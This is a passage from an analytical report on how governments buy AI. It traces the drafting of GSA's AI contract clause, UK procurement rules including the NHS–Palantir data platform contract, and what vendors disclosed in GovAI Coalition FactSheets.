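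A year later the agency is in a weaker position because its staff have built the chatbot into their work, and switching to a rival would cost, say, $1.5 million in retraining and new software. If the rival charges $3 million, the first vendor can charge almost $4.5 million the next year and still keep the contract. Or it can charge $3 million and refuse any clause that the agency values at less than $1.5 million. The agency should therefore ask for audit rights, test terms and exit terms at the start, when the low price makes tough negotiation seem unnecessary.

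Keeping several vendors reduces this problem. *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026) reports that by September 2026, when OpenAI had a new OneGov agreement, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had access to four AI tools, and more than 70 percent of its staff used language models. An agency with four tools can credibly threaten to drop one, provided its staff don't all depend on the same one.

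## The General Services Administration's AI clause in three versions

OMB's memoranda leave the wording of AI contracts to each agency. GSA has since written clause 552.239-7001 for the contracts that many agencies buy through. Ramish and Colson (2026), in *1st AI Acquisition Regulation Raises Contractor Concerns*, describe it as the first acquisition regulation clause specifically about AI systems. GSA published drafts on March 6 and June 17, 2026, and the final text took effect on October 19. Between versions, vendors, trade associations and scholars told GSA what they wanted it to change. Comparing the texts therefore gives some idea of how much influence a very large buyer and its vendors have on each other.

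### One buyer for many agencies

GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule (MAS), a set of long-term contracts with commercial vendors. It negotiates the general terms, and other agencies place orders under the contracts. To change the terms, GSA "refreshes" the standard solicitation and makes the same changes to existing contracts. McCarter & English's *Total GSA Schedule Makeover* (2025) explains that this keeps the terms uniform, whatever stage each contract has reached.

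GSA is thus a little like the office that writes the audit terms for all fifty cities in the earlier example. But vendors can also reach GSA's customers in other ways. Will reported in August that companies had warned during the second comment period that they might have to seek government work outside GSA. If agencies would buy from them that way, GSA has less bargaining power than its number of customers suggests.

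GSA adopted the final text as a **class deviation**. An agency normally changes its purchasing regulation through formal rulemaking, with a published proposal and a period for public comment. A class deviation lets it use different wording in a class of contracts before it completes that process. Under GSA's (2026) general instructions to contracting officers, a deviation applies to new contracts from its effective date. Officers may use it earlier, and they decide whether to add it to contracts already signed.

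In January, Koses (2026) approved a set of deviations in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* to carry out an executive order for simpler purchasing rules. GSA later added the AI clause to this set. The agency can either rescind a deviation or make it permanent, so a vendor has less reason to redesign a product for this clause than for a settled regulation.

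### From March to October

GSA released the first draft through the comment process for a Schedule refresh, without formal rulemaking (Sheppard Mullin, *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts*, 2026). Vendors at first had two weeks to comment. GSA (2026) later extended the deadline to April 3 but announced that it would not formally answer the comments.

The clause was due to enter contracts in March or April. Industry feedback delayed it, and GSA also left it out of the next refresh, on June 4, according to Federal Schedules' *GSA MAS Refresh 32* (2026). Two weeks later, GSA published a revised draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by August 3. At a listening session in July, officials asked for specific and actionable suggestions, Alston & Bird reports. GSA received more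 than 75 comments by the deadline and issued the final text on September 28, about half a year after the clause was first due to enter contracts.

The table below compares three versions of the clause: the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026); the June draft, as described by law firms and trade groups; and the final wording, as described in Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). A dash means the table omits the June wording.

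| Subject | March 6 draft | June 17 draft | Final text, October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that a contractor supplies or uses in doing the work | Language models that process government data, with exceptions for incidental functions and AI embedded in commercial products | Language model products that the government buys, including document and productivity tools; not contractors' internal tools |
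| License for any lawful purpose | Yes; the system may not refuse tasks because of the vendor's own policies | Narrower license | No reported return to the March wording |
| Foreign components | Banned | Screening based on risk | Foreign-control rules remain, with exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
| Government data | Government owns its data and custom work; no training on them | Same, with protection for the vendor's existing material | Wider protection for the vendor's material; training ban apparently kept |
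| Neutrality | Both "unbiased AI principles", with DEI as an example of dogma | Principles kept | "Reasonable efforts" toward factual answers; most neutrality wording gone |
| Government testing | Automated tests at any time | — | Automated tests |
| Notice of harmful changes | Seven days | — | Seven days |
| Suspension | Until the vendor resolves performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every provider of its AI | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
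| Precedence | Clause overrides vendors' terms | — | Clause overrides vendors' terms, including click-through terms |

The June draft had a narrower scope, but PilieroMazza (2026) judged that contractors still within it faced duties that were "far more detailed and enforceable" than before.

### What the vendors removed

The March draft would have given the government an irrevocable license, for the length of the contract, to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing a task because of the vendor's discretionary policies, although the vendor would not have had to retrain the model. For example, if a vendor prohibited customers from using its chatbot to infer people's political views from their posts, an agency with lawful grounds for doing this could have insisted, and the vendor would have had to remove any filter that blocked it. The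 Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting over limits of this kind at the time. The draft would have allowed an agency and a vendor to agree to revise the license in an individual order.

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) lists the license, the draft's broad scope and its ban on foreign components among the main targets of industry criticism. GSA had narrowed all three by June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes GSA as pulling back from the license in the new draft, and PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the change.

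The foreign ban had covered any component that a non-US entity made, developed or controlled. Read literally, that would include an open-source code library from a university in Toronto. PSC also welcomed the ban's replacement, risk-based screening of foreign ownership.

According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), the March clause also covered AI that contractors only used to perform a contract. A consulting firm that used a chatbot to tidy its meeting notes would have had to comply. The final clause normally exempts such tools if the contractor neither delivers them to the government nor gives it access to them. But it expressly covers document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature. The June draft had an exception for embedded commercial products, according to PubKGroup, so some makers of office software may have more duties under the final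 clause than under the draft.

The hardest argument was over who should be responsible for a model that one company builds and another sells. Nvidia, a chipmaker that also publishes open models, objected that the June draft put duties on developers who might never receive government data. Palantir, whose platform gives customers access to other companies' models, called it irrational to hold the platform provider responsible for models it does not control. Microsoft also raised concerns about open and third-party models. Nvidia's and Palantir's complaints were both fair, but if GSA had accepted both, nobody would have been responsible for a downloaded model.

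GSA mostly adopted the position of Nvidia, whose external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, had written that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June version passed the duties down the entire supply chain, even to companies outside the main contract. The final text passes them down only to subcontractors that handle government data. If a contractor downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers, the developer never sees the agency's questions and has no duties under the clause. If the contractor instead sends each question to the developer's servers, the developer is handling government data, and the contractor must pass the terms on.

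Palantir got less of what it wanted. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must now use "best efforts" in vetting its AI subcontractors, whereas the June draft required due diligence. Palantir had also urged GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no independent authority to make one for the whole government, but GSA went ahead with it.

Supporters of open models got only part of what they wanted. In July, more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Palantir, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But the final clause exempts a model from the flow-down of foreign-control rules only if its code and training data are public too. Most well-known open models don't qualify because their developers keep the training data private.

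The proposal closest to the final text came from Jessica Tillipman, a law professor. At the July listening session, she suggested three questions for deciding which information to protect: whether it is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone can infer how the government operates even if no single record reveals it. Will (2026) observes in *‘Hallelujah’* that the clause's new definition of "government usage context" covers nearly the same points. A vendor's logs might show, for example, that an agency had asked 400 questions about one steel company in a week. Each question could be harmless by itself, but together they would suggest an investigation.

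It is much harder to say who got the neutrality language removed, because companies and civil liberties groups both objected to it. The March draft repeated the president's two principles, including the DEI example that OMB had dropped. Over the summer, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other groups told GSA that the principles were one of their main concerns. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members make a significant share of the sales under GSA contracts, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a contractor operating someone else's model generally could not guarantee its neutrality.

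The final clause drops the list of principles and the ban on building partisan or ideological judgments into a model. Tillipman greeted the deletion with "Hallelujah" and said it reflected how unworkable the requirement was. But the contractor must still provide documents and test methods related to the principles on request. The executive order and OMB's memorandum still bind agencies, so an agency may have to put neutrality terms back into its own order.

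GSA has not matched its changes to particular comments, and it does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison. The evidence that Nvidia and Tillipman influenced the clause is fairly strong, because their suggestions were specific and the final wording is very close to them. The evidence for any one commenter's influence is weaker where many people asked for the same change. GSA may also have begun by asking for more than it expected to get, in which case the changes between March and October exaggerate the vendors' power. Companies are also not bound by their comments, and one that calls a term unworkable in August may sign a contract containing it in November.

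### What GSA kept

Most of the terms the vendors got removed would have taken away control over their products, such as the choice of permitted uses and components. The remaining terms mostly have little effect on vendors until something goes wrong. GSA kept these terms despite the vendors' objections, though a vendor accepts them only by signing.

Suppose an agency places a $2 million order for a chatbot that answers its staff's questions about federal regulations. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model so that it prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The contractor must also have the model acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

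This is the clause's main behavior requirement, and it is weak. It sets no error rate and no longer requires the system to be "truthful", as the March draft did. A contractor that tested the chatbot and fixed the faults it found could probably show reasonable efforts even if 14 percent of the answers were still wrong. A reseller can do even less, because it can configure another company's model but cannot retrain it.

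The government's right to test is more useful. The agency may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. The March draft let the government keep its test questions secret, which makes it harder for a vendor to prepare the model for those questions alone and harder to dispute a bad result.

Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, told Will that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worries that officials could use the phrase to reject a vendor over content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also thinks an official could use the clause to coerce a vendor, though the shorter text leaves less room for this. GSA has removed the vague principles from the vendor's duties but kept a similarly vague standard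 in its own tests.

The contractor has seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model's answers worse or less truthful. In the March draft, the period began when the contractor identified the problem. If the final text keeps that rule, agency staff may already be using the worse version when the notice arrives. Suppose the contractor updates a chatbot on March 1 and discovers on March 10 that it now invents section numbers. The contractor could wait until March 17 to tell the agency, and by then staff would have relied on the chatbot for 16 days. Eastbrook's proposed clause would have prevented this by forbidding a new model until it had passed the city's test.

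The March draft also required the vendor to make a reasonable effort to let the government try a new model before the old one was withdrawn, for 30 days if the new model was a major version and 15 days if it was a minor one. An agency could use that time to run its own questions on both versions, and would learn more from the results than from the vendor's notice.

A contractor that materially violates the clause must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. In the March version, the 72-hour rule applied to security incidents. The reporting duty is most useful for the ban on training, because a buyer can rarely detect a breach of that ban. But the contractor must first notice the violation and judge it to be material.

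Suspension is probably the strongest remedy. The June draft allowed the government to suspend use of the model until the vendor had satisfactorily addressed performance issues. The current version allows the government to suspend use "at any time", so not every change between drafts softened the clause. If the chatbot's score on the agency's questions falls from 94 to 86 percent, the agency can suspend use that afternoon without proving a breach.

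How much money a suspension costs the vendor depends on how the vendor charges. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new agreement with GSA offers agencies a 40 percent discount on usage-based prices with no minimum purchase. Under such pricing, a vendor earns nothing from an agency that has stopped using its model, while a vendor that has already collected a fixed annual fee has less to lose.

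The agency may also terminate the order for cause and charge the vendor for decommissioning the system. The March draft put no limit on these costs but allowed them only for violations of the neutrality principles. In June, GSA capped the costs and required that the vendor get written notice and a chance to fix the fault. The final cap is 25 percent of the affected order, or at most $500,000 on the $2 million chatbot. If shutting it down costs $800,000, the agency pays the remaining $300,000.

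Because the cap ties this remedy to the price, the remedy is nearly worthless for the almost free chatbot deals GSA negotiated in 2025. If an agency's whole order is Google's 47-cent offer, a quarter of it is less than 12 cents. An agency that wants real protection during a promotional period would have to negotiate it separately.

The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. A federal buyer who uses the clause therefore starts from GSA's terms on the subjects it covers, even on a small purchase that nobody negotiates.

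### After the effective date

The clause has applied to new GSA contracts for language model products since October 19. GSA planned to add it to the Schedule through Refresh 34 on November 6, but it is unclear whether that update went out on time. PSC had asked for a phased start. GSA made the clause mandatory three weeks after releasing the text.

No vendor is yet known to have refused a federal contract because of the final clause. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said in October that the clause had many improvements but warned that several parts could still make it harder for technology companies to sell to the government. Will also asked three of the summer's critics for their reaction. Palantir and Nvidia did not respond, and Microsoft declined to comment.

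There is no clear sign of compliance either. On October 27, eight days after the clause took effect, GSA announced that it had expanded an earlier agreement with Anthropic. The expansion shows that Anthropic was still willing to sell through GSA, but not that it accepted the clause's terms. Wilkinson's report on the agreement does not mention the clause.

The clause is less than seven weeks old, too recent for evidence that it has changed any product. Agencies and vendors will be the first to see the records that could provide that evidence, such as test results, seven-day notices and suspension orders. The clause has been published, and vendors have probably signed contracts containing it, though this is undocumented.

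Other customers could adopt the clause's wording before any change in the models reaches them. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends that private companies, when they next renew a contract, borrow the clause's combination of notice, access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer, but cautions them not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power.

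## UK purchasing rules for AI

The UK has done less than GSA to dictate the wording of AI contracts. Its binding purchasing law treats AI like any other purchase, and most of what the government has written about buying AI is advice. The main AI-specific duty, to publish a record of algorithmic tools, falls on the public body, not the vendor. A vendor's obligations therefore depend almost entirely on the contract it signs. The best-documented example is the National Health Service's contract with Palantir, a US data analytics company.

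### What binds and what advises

The Procurement Act 2023 applies to purchases that began on or after February 24, 2025. Some of its general duties could help a buyer of AI, although it doesn't specify how an AI system must perform. For a contract worth more than £5 million, the buyer normally has to set at least three key performance indicators, publish the vendor's results every year, and publish the contract itself, minus sensitive commercial information. A department buying a chatbot could make the share of correct answers one of the three indicators, and outsiders could follow it from year to year. But the department would also comply if its three indicators were uptime, helpdesk speed and staff training.

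The Act also helps existing vendors by letting a buyer skip the competition if changing suppliers would cause disproportionate technical difficulties. A notice on Find a Tender, the government's tender site, lists this as one of two grounds for directly awarding a contract for defense work on Palantir systems. A buyer that neglects exit terms in its first contract may therefore have a lawful reason not to hold a competition for the second.

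The government's main notice to purchasing staff about AI is *PPN 017* (2025), a procurement policy note for central departments, their executive agencies and other national public bodies. It is an "information note", and much of it concerns vendors that use AI to write their bids. It offers three sample questions for bidders, two about AI in the bid and one about whether the product or service itself uses AI. Buyers should not score the answers to these, but may score questions of their own if they announce this in advance. The previous version, *PPN 02/24 Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2024), called the questions optional, and the 2025 update changed the terminology but not the policy.

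*PPN 017* is most useful on AI that comes as part of another purchase. In its example, a department buys a video conferencing system that includes automatic transcription. The department will probably want a term banning the vendor from training models on the meetings without written approval. GSA's clause already includes such a ban, whereas the note leaves each department to write its own.

Two longer texts are also only advisory. The Cabinet Office and the former Office for Artificial Intelligence wrote guidelines for AI procurement with the World Economic Forum, and in February 2025 the government published its AI Playbook, a general handbook for officials. The Digital, Data and Technology Playbook, which includes guidance on AI, has more force because central departments and their associated bodies must follow it or explain why they haven't, according to Crown Commercial Service's *AI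 Buyers Guidance*.

The Crown Commercial Service has also run framework agreements, which work much like GSA's Schedule, but vendors add their own terms. The terms Palantir (2026) submitted for G-Cloud 15, a framework for cloud services, let a customer ask once a year for a security audit report, a letter confirming a penetration test, and a security certificate. None of these would show whether the software's analysis is accurate. The framework's general terms may add other rights, but a council relying on Palantir's terms alone would have much weaker audit rights than NHS England, which can send in its own auditor.

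### The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

The government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 as a common template for describing algorithmic tools. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes the standard's two tiers, a plain-language summary for the public and a detailed account for experts. The second tier covers how staff use the tool in making decisions, the model and its data, and the risks. It also has fields for the supplier's name and role, the purchasing procedure, and the supplier's access to government data, so a fully completed record would reveal a fair amount about the contract.

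Suppose a department buys a tool that ranks grant applications by risk of fraud. Its staff can explain how they handle high-scoring applications, but they can't describe the training data, the type of model or the error rate unless the vendor has told them. The official *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* covers tools bought from third parties as well as tools built in-house, so the department has to publish information it may not have, while the standard places no duty on the vendor.

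A contract can close this gap by requiring the vendor to supply information that a department could otherwise get only through the vendor's goodwill. Amsterdam's clauses oblige the vendor to fill in a register entry if the city asks. The NHS contract has a broader term requiring Palantir to supply relevant information about its services within five working days of a request, unless this would exceed a cost limit in freedom of information law.

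*Designing transparency for government AI* reports that publishing records became mandatory in 2025 for central departments and their arm's-length bodies, which are public organizations that work with some independence from ministers. Local councils can choose whether to publish them.

For years the government published few records of the AI tools it used. In 2024 the National Audit Office reported that 32 of the 87 public bodies it surveyed were using AI. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for Parliament, found only 33 published records in January 2025 and criticized the slow progress. By April 2026 there were 125. The government had promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish a record of every relevant tool departments had identified by March 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that it did.

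The increase suggests that a duty with a deadline worked better than an invitation. But the target covered only tools that departments had found, and it left out arm's-length bodies such as NHS England. Departments may also withhold sensitive information, including commercial secrets. A record counts toward the total even if its answer about the model's performance is vague, so the 125 records are good evidence that departments complied but weak evidence that vendors disclosed anything new.

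### The NHS contract with Palantir

NHS England's Federated Data Platform connects records that hospitals and health planners hold in different systems. A hospital can use it, for example, to match patients waiting for surgery with free operating rooms. NHS England signed the contract with Palantir on November 22, 2023. The contract is worth about £182 million and could rise to £330 million, and payment depends on use (NHS England, 2024).

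NHS England's contract with Palantir, the *FDP Services Agreement* (2023), is based on the Model Services Contract, the government's template for large service contracts, according to a ministerial answer published by UK Parliament (2026). None of the agreement's 46 clause headings mentions AI. The limits on what Palantir may do with AI come from the terms on data.

NHS England first published its Palantir contract in December 2023, with 417 of the 586 pages blanked out, including clause 23 on personal data. A spokesman attributed the redactions to the contract's size and complexity, commercial sensitivities and data security, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE publishes heavily redacted Palantir FDP contract*. The NHS's lawyers later gave another reason in a letter quoted in Good Law Project's *NHS signed Palantir contract* (2024). They said clause 23 and the schedules had still been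 "subject to commercial negotiation" in mid-December, weeks after the signing.

Good Law Project, a campaign group that was threatening to sue, thinks such negotiations are unlawful and unfair to the losing bidders. The NHS has a partial defense, because clause 23 did not take effect on signature and the contract formally began only in March 2024. But a buyer usually has the most bargaining power while rival bidders remain, and NHS England was still settling the terms on patients' data after it had announced the winner.

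The NHS published a fuller version of its Palantir data contract on March 21, 2024. Good Law Project's *A win in the fight for transparency over Palantir’s NHS data contract* (2024) credits the group's legal action for the release. The NHS had said in December that it was still working on the redactions, so it might have released more of the contract without the legal action, though perhaps not as much or as soon.

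In NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement*, the schedule that describes Palantir's product is still redacted except for its heading. Palantir must deliver the service in accordance with that schedule, so outsiders can't check whether it has. The product information and the prices stay confidential for five years after the contract ends.

NHS England also redacted the limits on Palantir's liability from the published contract, including the limit for losing NHS data or breaking data protection law. The public can read that Palantir must not misuse patients' data, but can't see how much it would have to pay if it did. A later sentence, apparently left in by mistake, raises "one hundred and fifty per cent" to 200 percent for deliberate breaches. This suggests that at least one of the redacted limits is 150 percent of some sum, presumably the charges.

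These omissions were largely the NHS's own choice. Under clause 22, it must consult Palantir about redactions but makes the final decision itself.

Clause 20 authorizes Palantir to identify, access or use NHS data on the platform only in the course of providing the service. Palantir also may not try to identify patients from data with identifying details removed, unless the NHS asks it to as part of the work. NHS England's *Contract explainer* explicitly lists training an AI model on NHS data among the things Palantir cannot do, along with selling the data in anonymized form.

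The ban does not cover everything Palantir learns. Clause 21 lets either party use techniques, ideas and know-how from the work in its normal business, as long as it doesn't disclose confidential information or infringe intellectual property. If Palantir's engineers find a better way to schedule operations, they can probably use the idea for a hospital in Ohio, but they can't use the patient records there.

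NHS England or an auditor it appoints may inspect how Palantir processes personal data, and Palantir must keep records that demonstrate its compliance. These rights are stronger than many buyers get, but the contract is weaker on product changes. Palantir must give three months' notice of new software and upgrades, but updates to its cloud product, Foundry, are exempt. The software schedule lists only a subscription to Foundry, so the notice rule as signed covers practically none of the software the NHS uses.

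In May 2026, Digital Health News reported that the NHS was giving staff of companies including Palantir "unlimited access" to identifiable patient data. Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir's UK business, replied that the phrase described a technical permission in one staging environment, not access to all NHS patient data. The National Data Guardian, an official who advises on the use of health data, had not known how the companies' staff got access and asked NHS England to explain.

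The following month, the health minister Preet Kaur Gill apologized to MPs. NHS England's data protection assessment had referred to "NHS staff" when it should have referred to authorized users and support staff, according to Digital Health News' *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026). Gill insisted only the description had been wrong. Staff needed a legitimate purpose, their access was time-limited, and the contract allowed the NHS to audit who had used what.

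If she is right, Palantir did not break the contract. Clause 20 limits why engineers may access the data, but not how many may do so or how much they may see. After the fuller contract came out, HSJ, a trade journal for health managers, had remarked that people working on such a platform would sometimes need to "look under the bonnet", and that the NHS should be honest about it. The published clause was a better guide to who could see the data than the NHS's own assessment. An audit of the access logs would show whether Palantir's staff kept to the permitted purpose.

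On paper, the NHS is in a strong position to leave the contract. The contract can run for up to seven years, but the NHS committed to only three, until March 2027. Under clause 4, it would then end automatically unless NHS England gave at least 90 days' notice that it wanted to extend, so the government would not need to use the "break clause" that MPs and campaigners urged it to invoke. The NHS also owns the data model and the tools it commissioned, can export its data at any time, and has terms for moving to another supplier.

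Leaving proved difficult. By June 2026, 139 hospital trusts were live on the platform, according to DHInsights, and the NHS official in charge told MPs that a review would ask "how we exit and how can we exit". The review reportedly concluded that the NHS could not practically replace Palantir within four months. In *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, Hegarty (2026) objects on behalf of the campaign group Foxglove that the NHS did not have to move that quickly. The contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after termination.

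On November 16, the health minister James Frith announced a two-year extension, to March 2029, and called it "a bridge, not the destination". If the government had let the contract expire in March 2027 and used the full 24 months of exit support, that support would also have ended in March 2029, so the exit term seems to have offered the NHS as much time as the extension. Palantir would have spent those two years handing over the work, whereas under the extension it remains the regular supplier. However, the exit term would not have provided a replacement, and its cost is unclear.

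The new timetable leaves little time to change suppliers. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, reports that formal procurement will start in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. If it starts on July 1, the NHS will choose a supplier around the end of 2028 and have about three months to move more than a hundred trusts. If it starts in December, the choice will come after the contract has ended, and the NHS will probably need Palantir's exit support or one of the two further one-year extensions the contract allows. Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid for the new contract.

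That contract should fall under the Procurement Act, with its published indicators. Frith wants it to use open standards. The NHS could also require notice of changes to cloud software and publish the limits on liability. Imperial College London is leading an independent review of the platform, but the final report will not come out until 2029, too late to inform the tender.

### Agreements outside the purchasing rules

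The government also deals with AI companies through memoranda of understanding, which are published statements of what two parties intend to do together. It signed one with Anthropic in February 2025 and one with OpenAI that July. Both cover possible uses of AI in public services and cooperation with the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Neither memorandum is legally binding or gives the government an enforceable audit right or error limit. They also don't commit the government to buy anything, and any purchase must still follow the procurement rules.

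Supporters can argue that a memorandum lets officials influence a vendor at the right time. By the time a department invites bids, the company has already built its model, and a single contract is rarely large enough to make it build another. Regular contact lets officials explain what public services need while the company is still making decisions, and the institute may learn things about a model that no purchasing office would know to ask about. A memorandum also costs little and is easy to abandon.

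Critics can reply that the government gives the company public approval, access to senior officials, and an early view of what departments will want to buy, all of which are valuable. Rival bidders may get none of these. If officials then plan a service around one company's product, they will find it harder to insist on terms the company dislikes.

The Palantir case partly supports the critics. According to Good Law Project, the NHS gave Palantir a series of preliminary contracts without open competition, first to adapt a data platform and then to run it, before Palantir won the main contract in 2023. NHS England replies that several assessors chose the winner in an open tender using clear criteria. Both accounts can be true, since experience from earlier work can help a company win a fair competition. But the preliminary contracts were paid contracts for a working system, and a memorandum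 creates much less dependence.

A memorandum that leads to free trials or pilots would carry the same risk as GSA's one-dollar chatbots, so a department should settle its terms before the pilot starts. If the memoranda give the government early influence, its later contracts with these companies should contain stronger terms than other large customers get.

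## What vendors disclose when buyers ask

Under the UK's transparency standard, public bodies are asked to describe systems that sometimes only the vendor understands. In the US, San José asked companies directly about privacy and data use in their products, but they were hesitant to answer, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. The city's privacy staff learned that other governments had the same trouble, and in November 2023 about 50 agencies held the first meeting of what became the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments that writes shared AI policies and purchasing documents. It had more than 850 member agencies by August 2025 (GovAI Coalition, 2025).

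The coalition publishes a questionnaire for vendors, the AI FactSheet, and a contract addendum, the Vendor Agreement.

### The FactSheet and the Vendor Agreement

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 23 questions, which vendors answer in their own words. It asks what data the vendor used to train and test the system, how well the system performs, what biases it has and when it works poorly. It also asks whether customers can stay on the current model when the vendor releases a new one.

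Many of the boxes combine several questions. The performance box, for example, covers the vendor's metrics, the system's current scores on them, and how a user can monitor performance after launch. The form sets no minimum length or level of detail for answers.

A vendor can complete the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet for a particular purchase or submit it to the coalition's registry, where agencies look for products. An earlier version, *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, warned vendors that their answers might become public.

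The FactSheet is not binding by itself. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson et al., 2026) reports that, in practice, vendors now have to submit one to join the coalition or sell to its members. But the coalition mainly checks that the form is complete and leaves each government to judge the answers, so vendors are under very little pressure to answer well.

The Vendor Agreement is meant to add that pressure. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes it as a boilerplate addendum with ten provisions, covering subjects such as performance, bias, human oversight, incidents and auditing. The addendum also requires the vendor to submit a FactSheet and keep it current. Polsky and Doty, one of whom worked for San José, call voluntary commitments "important but not sufficient". Like other model clauses, the addendum becomes binding only when an agency attaches it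 to a signed contract. Agencies may rewrite it first, and cities use the coalition's templates selectively.

The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procurement Handbook* (2025) from Washington, DC's Office of Contracting and Procurement reproduces the coalition's FactSheet. It also includes an addendum that was probably adapted from the Vendor Agreement, since it covers the same subjects. Under the addendum, the vendor attests that its FactSheet accurately represents the system. The vendor must update the FactSheet every year and within 30 days of any substantive change, compared with seven days in GSA's clause.

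The rest of the addendum is stricter. If someone complains or reports that the system caused harm or nearly did, the vendor must investigate at the city's request and report what it finds. The city can order the vendor to stop using the system immediately. If the vendor doesn't resolve the incident promptly, the city can give it ten days to show either that it has fixed the system or that the system is unsuitable. The vendor must also monitor the system, give the city a way to do the same, and open its documents and staff to an audit at no extra charge. Any failure to comply is a material breach of the contract.

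The coalition hoped to have 200 FactSheets in its registry by March 2025, but five months later the registry had just over 50. Vendors can also give a FactSheet directly to an agency, so more exist than the registry lists, but the registry has clearly grown more slowly than the coalition's membership.

### What 39 FactSheets contained

Kuehnert and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, analyzed 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

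Two researchers scored the answers separately, using a rubric that the Center for Democracy & Technology had published for judging transparency about public-sector AI, and then settled their disagreements by discussion. An answer gets 1 point if it contains little or no relevant information, 2 if it contains some, and 3 if it is specific and substantive. The rubric measures how much a vendor disclosed, so a detailed but false answer could still get 3 points.

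Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for. Sixteen of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on use and context, often because they clearly described a task such as helping staff review permits.

Vendors disclosed much less about training data. On this topic, 22 sheets got the lowest score, ten got the middle score and seven got the highest. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images". Even the answers with the middle score rarely identified the people or places behind the data. For instance, one permit tool was trained on past project files from municipal permitting departments, but the vendor did not name the municipalities. Officials in a small town would want to know whether they were all large cities with different building rules.

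Twenty-one of the 39 sheets gave no performance results. (Elsewhere, the study counts 22 sheets with the lowest evaluation score.) Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a metric but gave no figure for it, which a vendor can easily do by answering the first question in the form's performance box and skipping the second. No answer about performance metrics got the top score, and none of the vendors' reported evaluations used a public data set. An agency therefore couldn't repeat a vendor's test or fairly compare two products' results.

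Vendors often said little about governance too. The form has a box for any information about the vendor's responsible AI strategy, and many vendors left it blank, supplied a broken link or wrote that the work was still "in progress".

Some vendors answered a question the buyer probably wasn't asking. When asked about performance, one reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A police chief or a permit office may care about that figure, but a report written faster can still get the facts wrong. The form does not specify which kind of performance vendors should report.

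### A weak answer and a usable one

Two vendors of chatbots for government staff answered the performance question very differently. One wrote that its system "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests" and customer feedback. That answer got 1 point, and an agency can't tell from it whether the chatbot is right 99 or 75 percent of the time.

The other vendor defined its measure, counting an answer as good only if it was correct and addressed what the user had specifically asked. It gave a current score of 79.5 percent and a target of 90 percent. This disclosure received 2 points. The score is more believable because it is unflattering, and an agency can use it to plan. If staff ask 1,000 questions a week, about 205 answers will be unsatisfactory, so somebody will have to check the answers.

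The second answer is still incomplete because it omits the size of the test. If the vendor asked only 200 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 85 percent. The agency also doesn't know who chose the questions or who marked the answers. An answer good enough for 3 points could still fit in the box, as in this invented one:

> In May 2026 we asked the chatbot 400 questions that residents of two client cities had sent us. Two city employees checked the answers against official web pages and judged 338 of them correct (84.5 percent). The chatbot refused to answer 41 questions and got 21 wrong, mostly about permit fees. We repeat the test whenever we change the model.

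Vendors' answers about training data also vary in how much they disclose. A company that detects objects in street images reported that its data were "collected with proprietary methods" and exceeded industry standards, which gives a buyer almost no information. The maker of a writing assistant got 3 points for explaining that it trains on a random sample of text from free, non-business accounts, after removing identifying details. A city can therefore keep its staff's writing out of the training data by keeping them off free accounts.

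### Why vendors held back

The vendors in the study gave three main reasons for their caution: legal risk, competition, and dependence on other companies' models.

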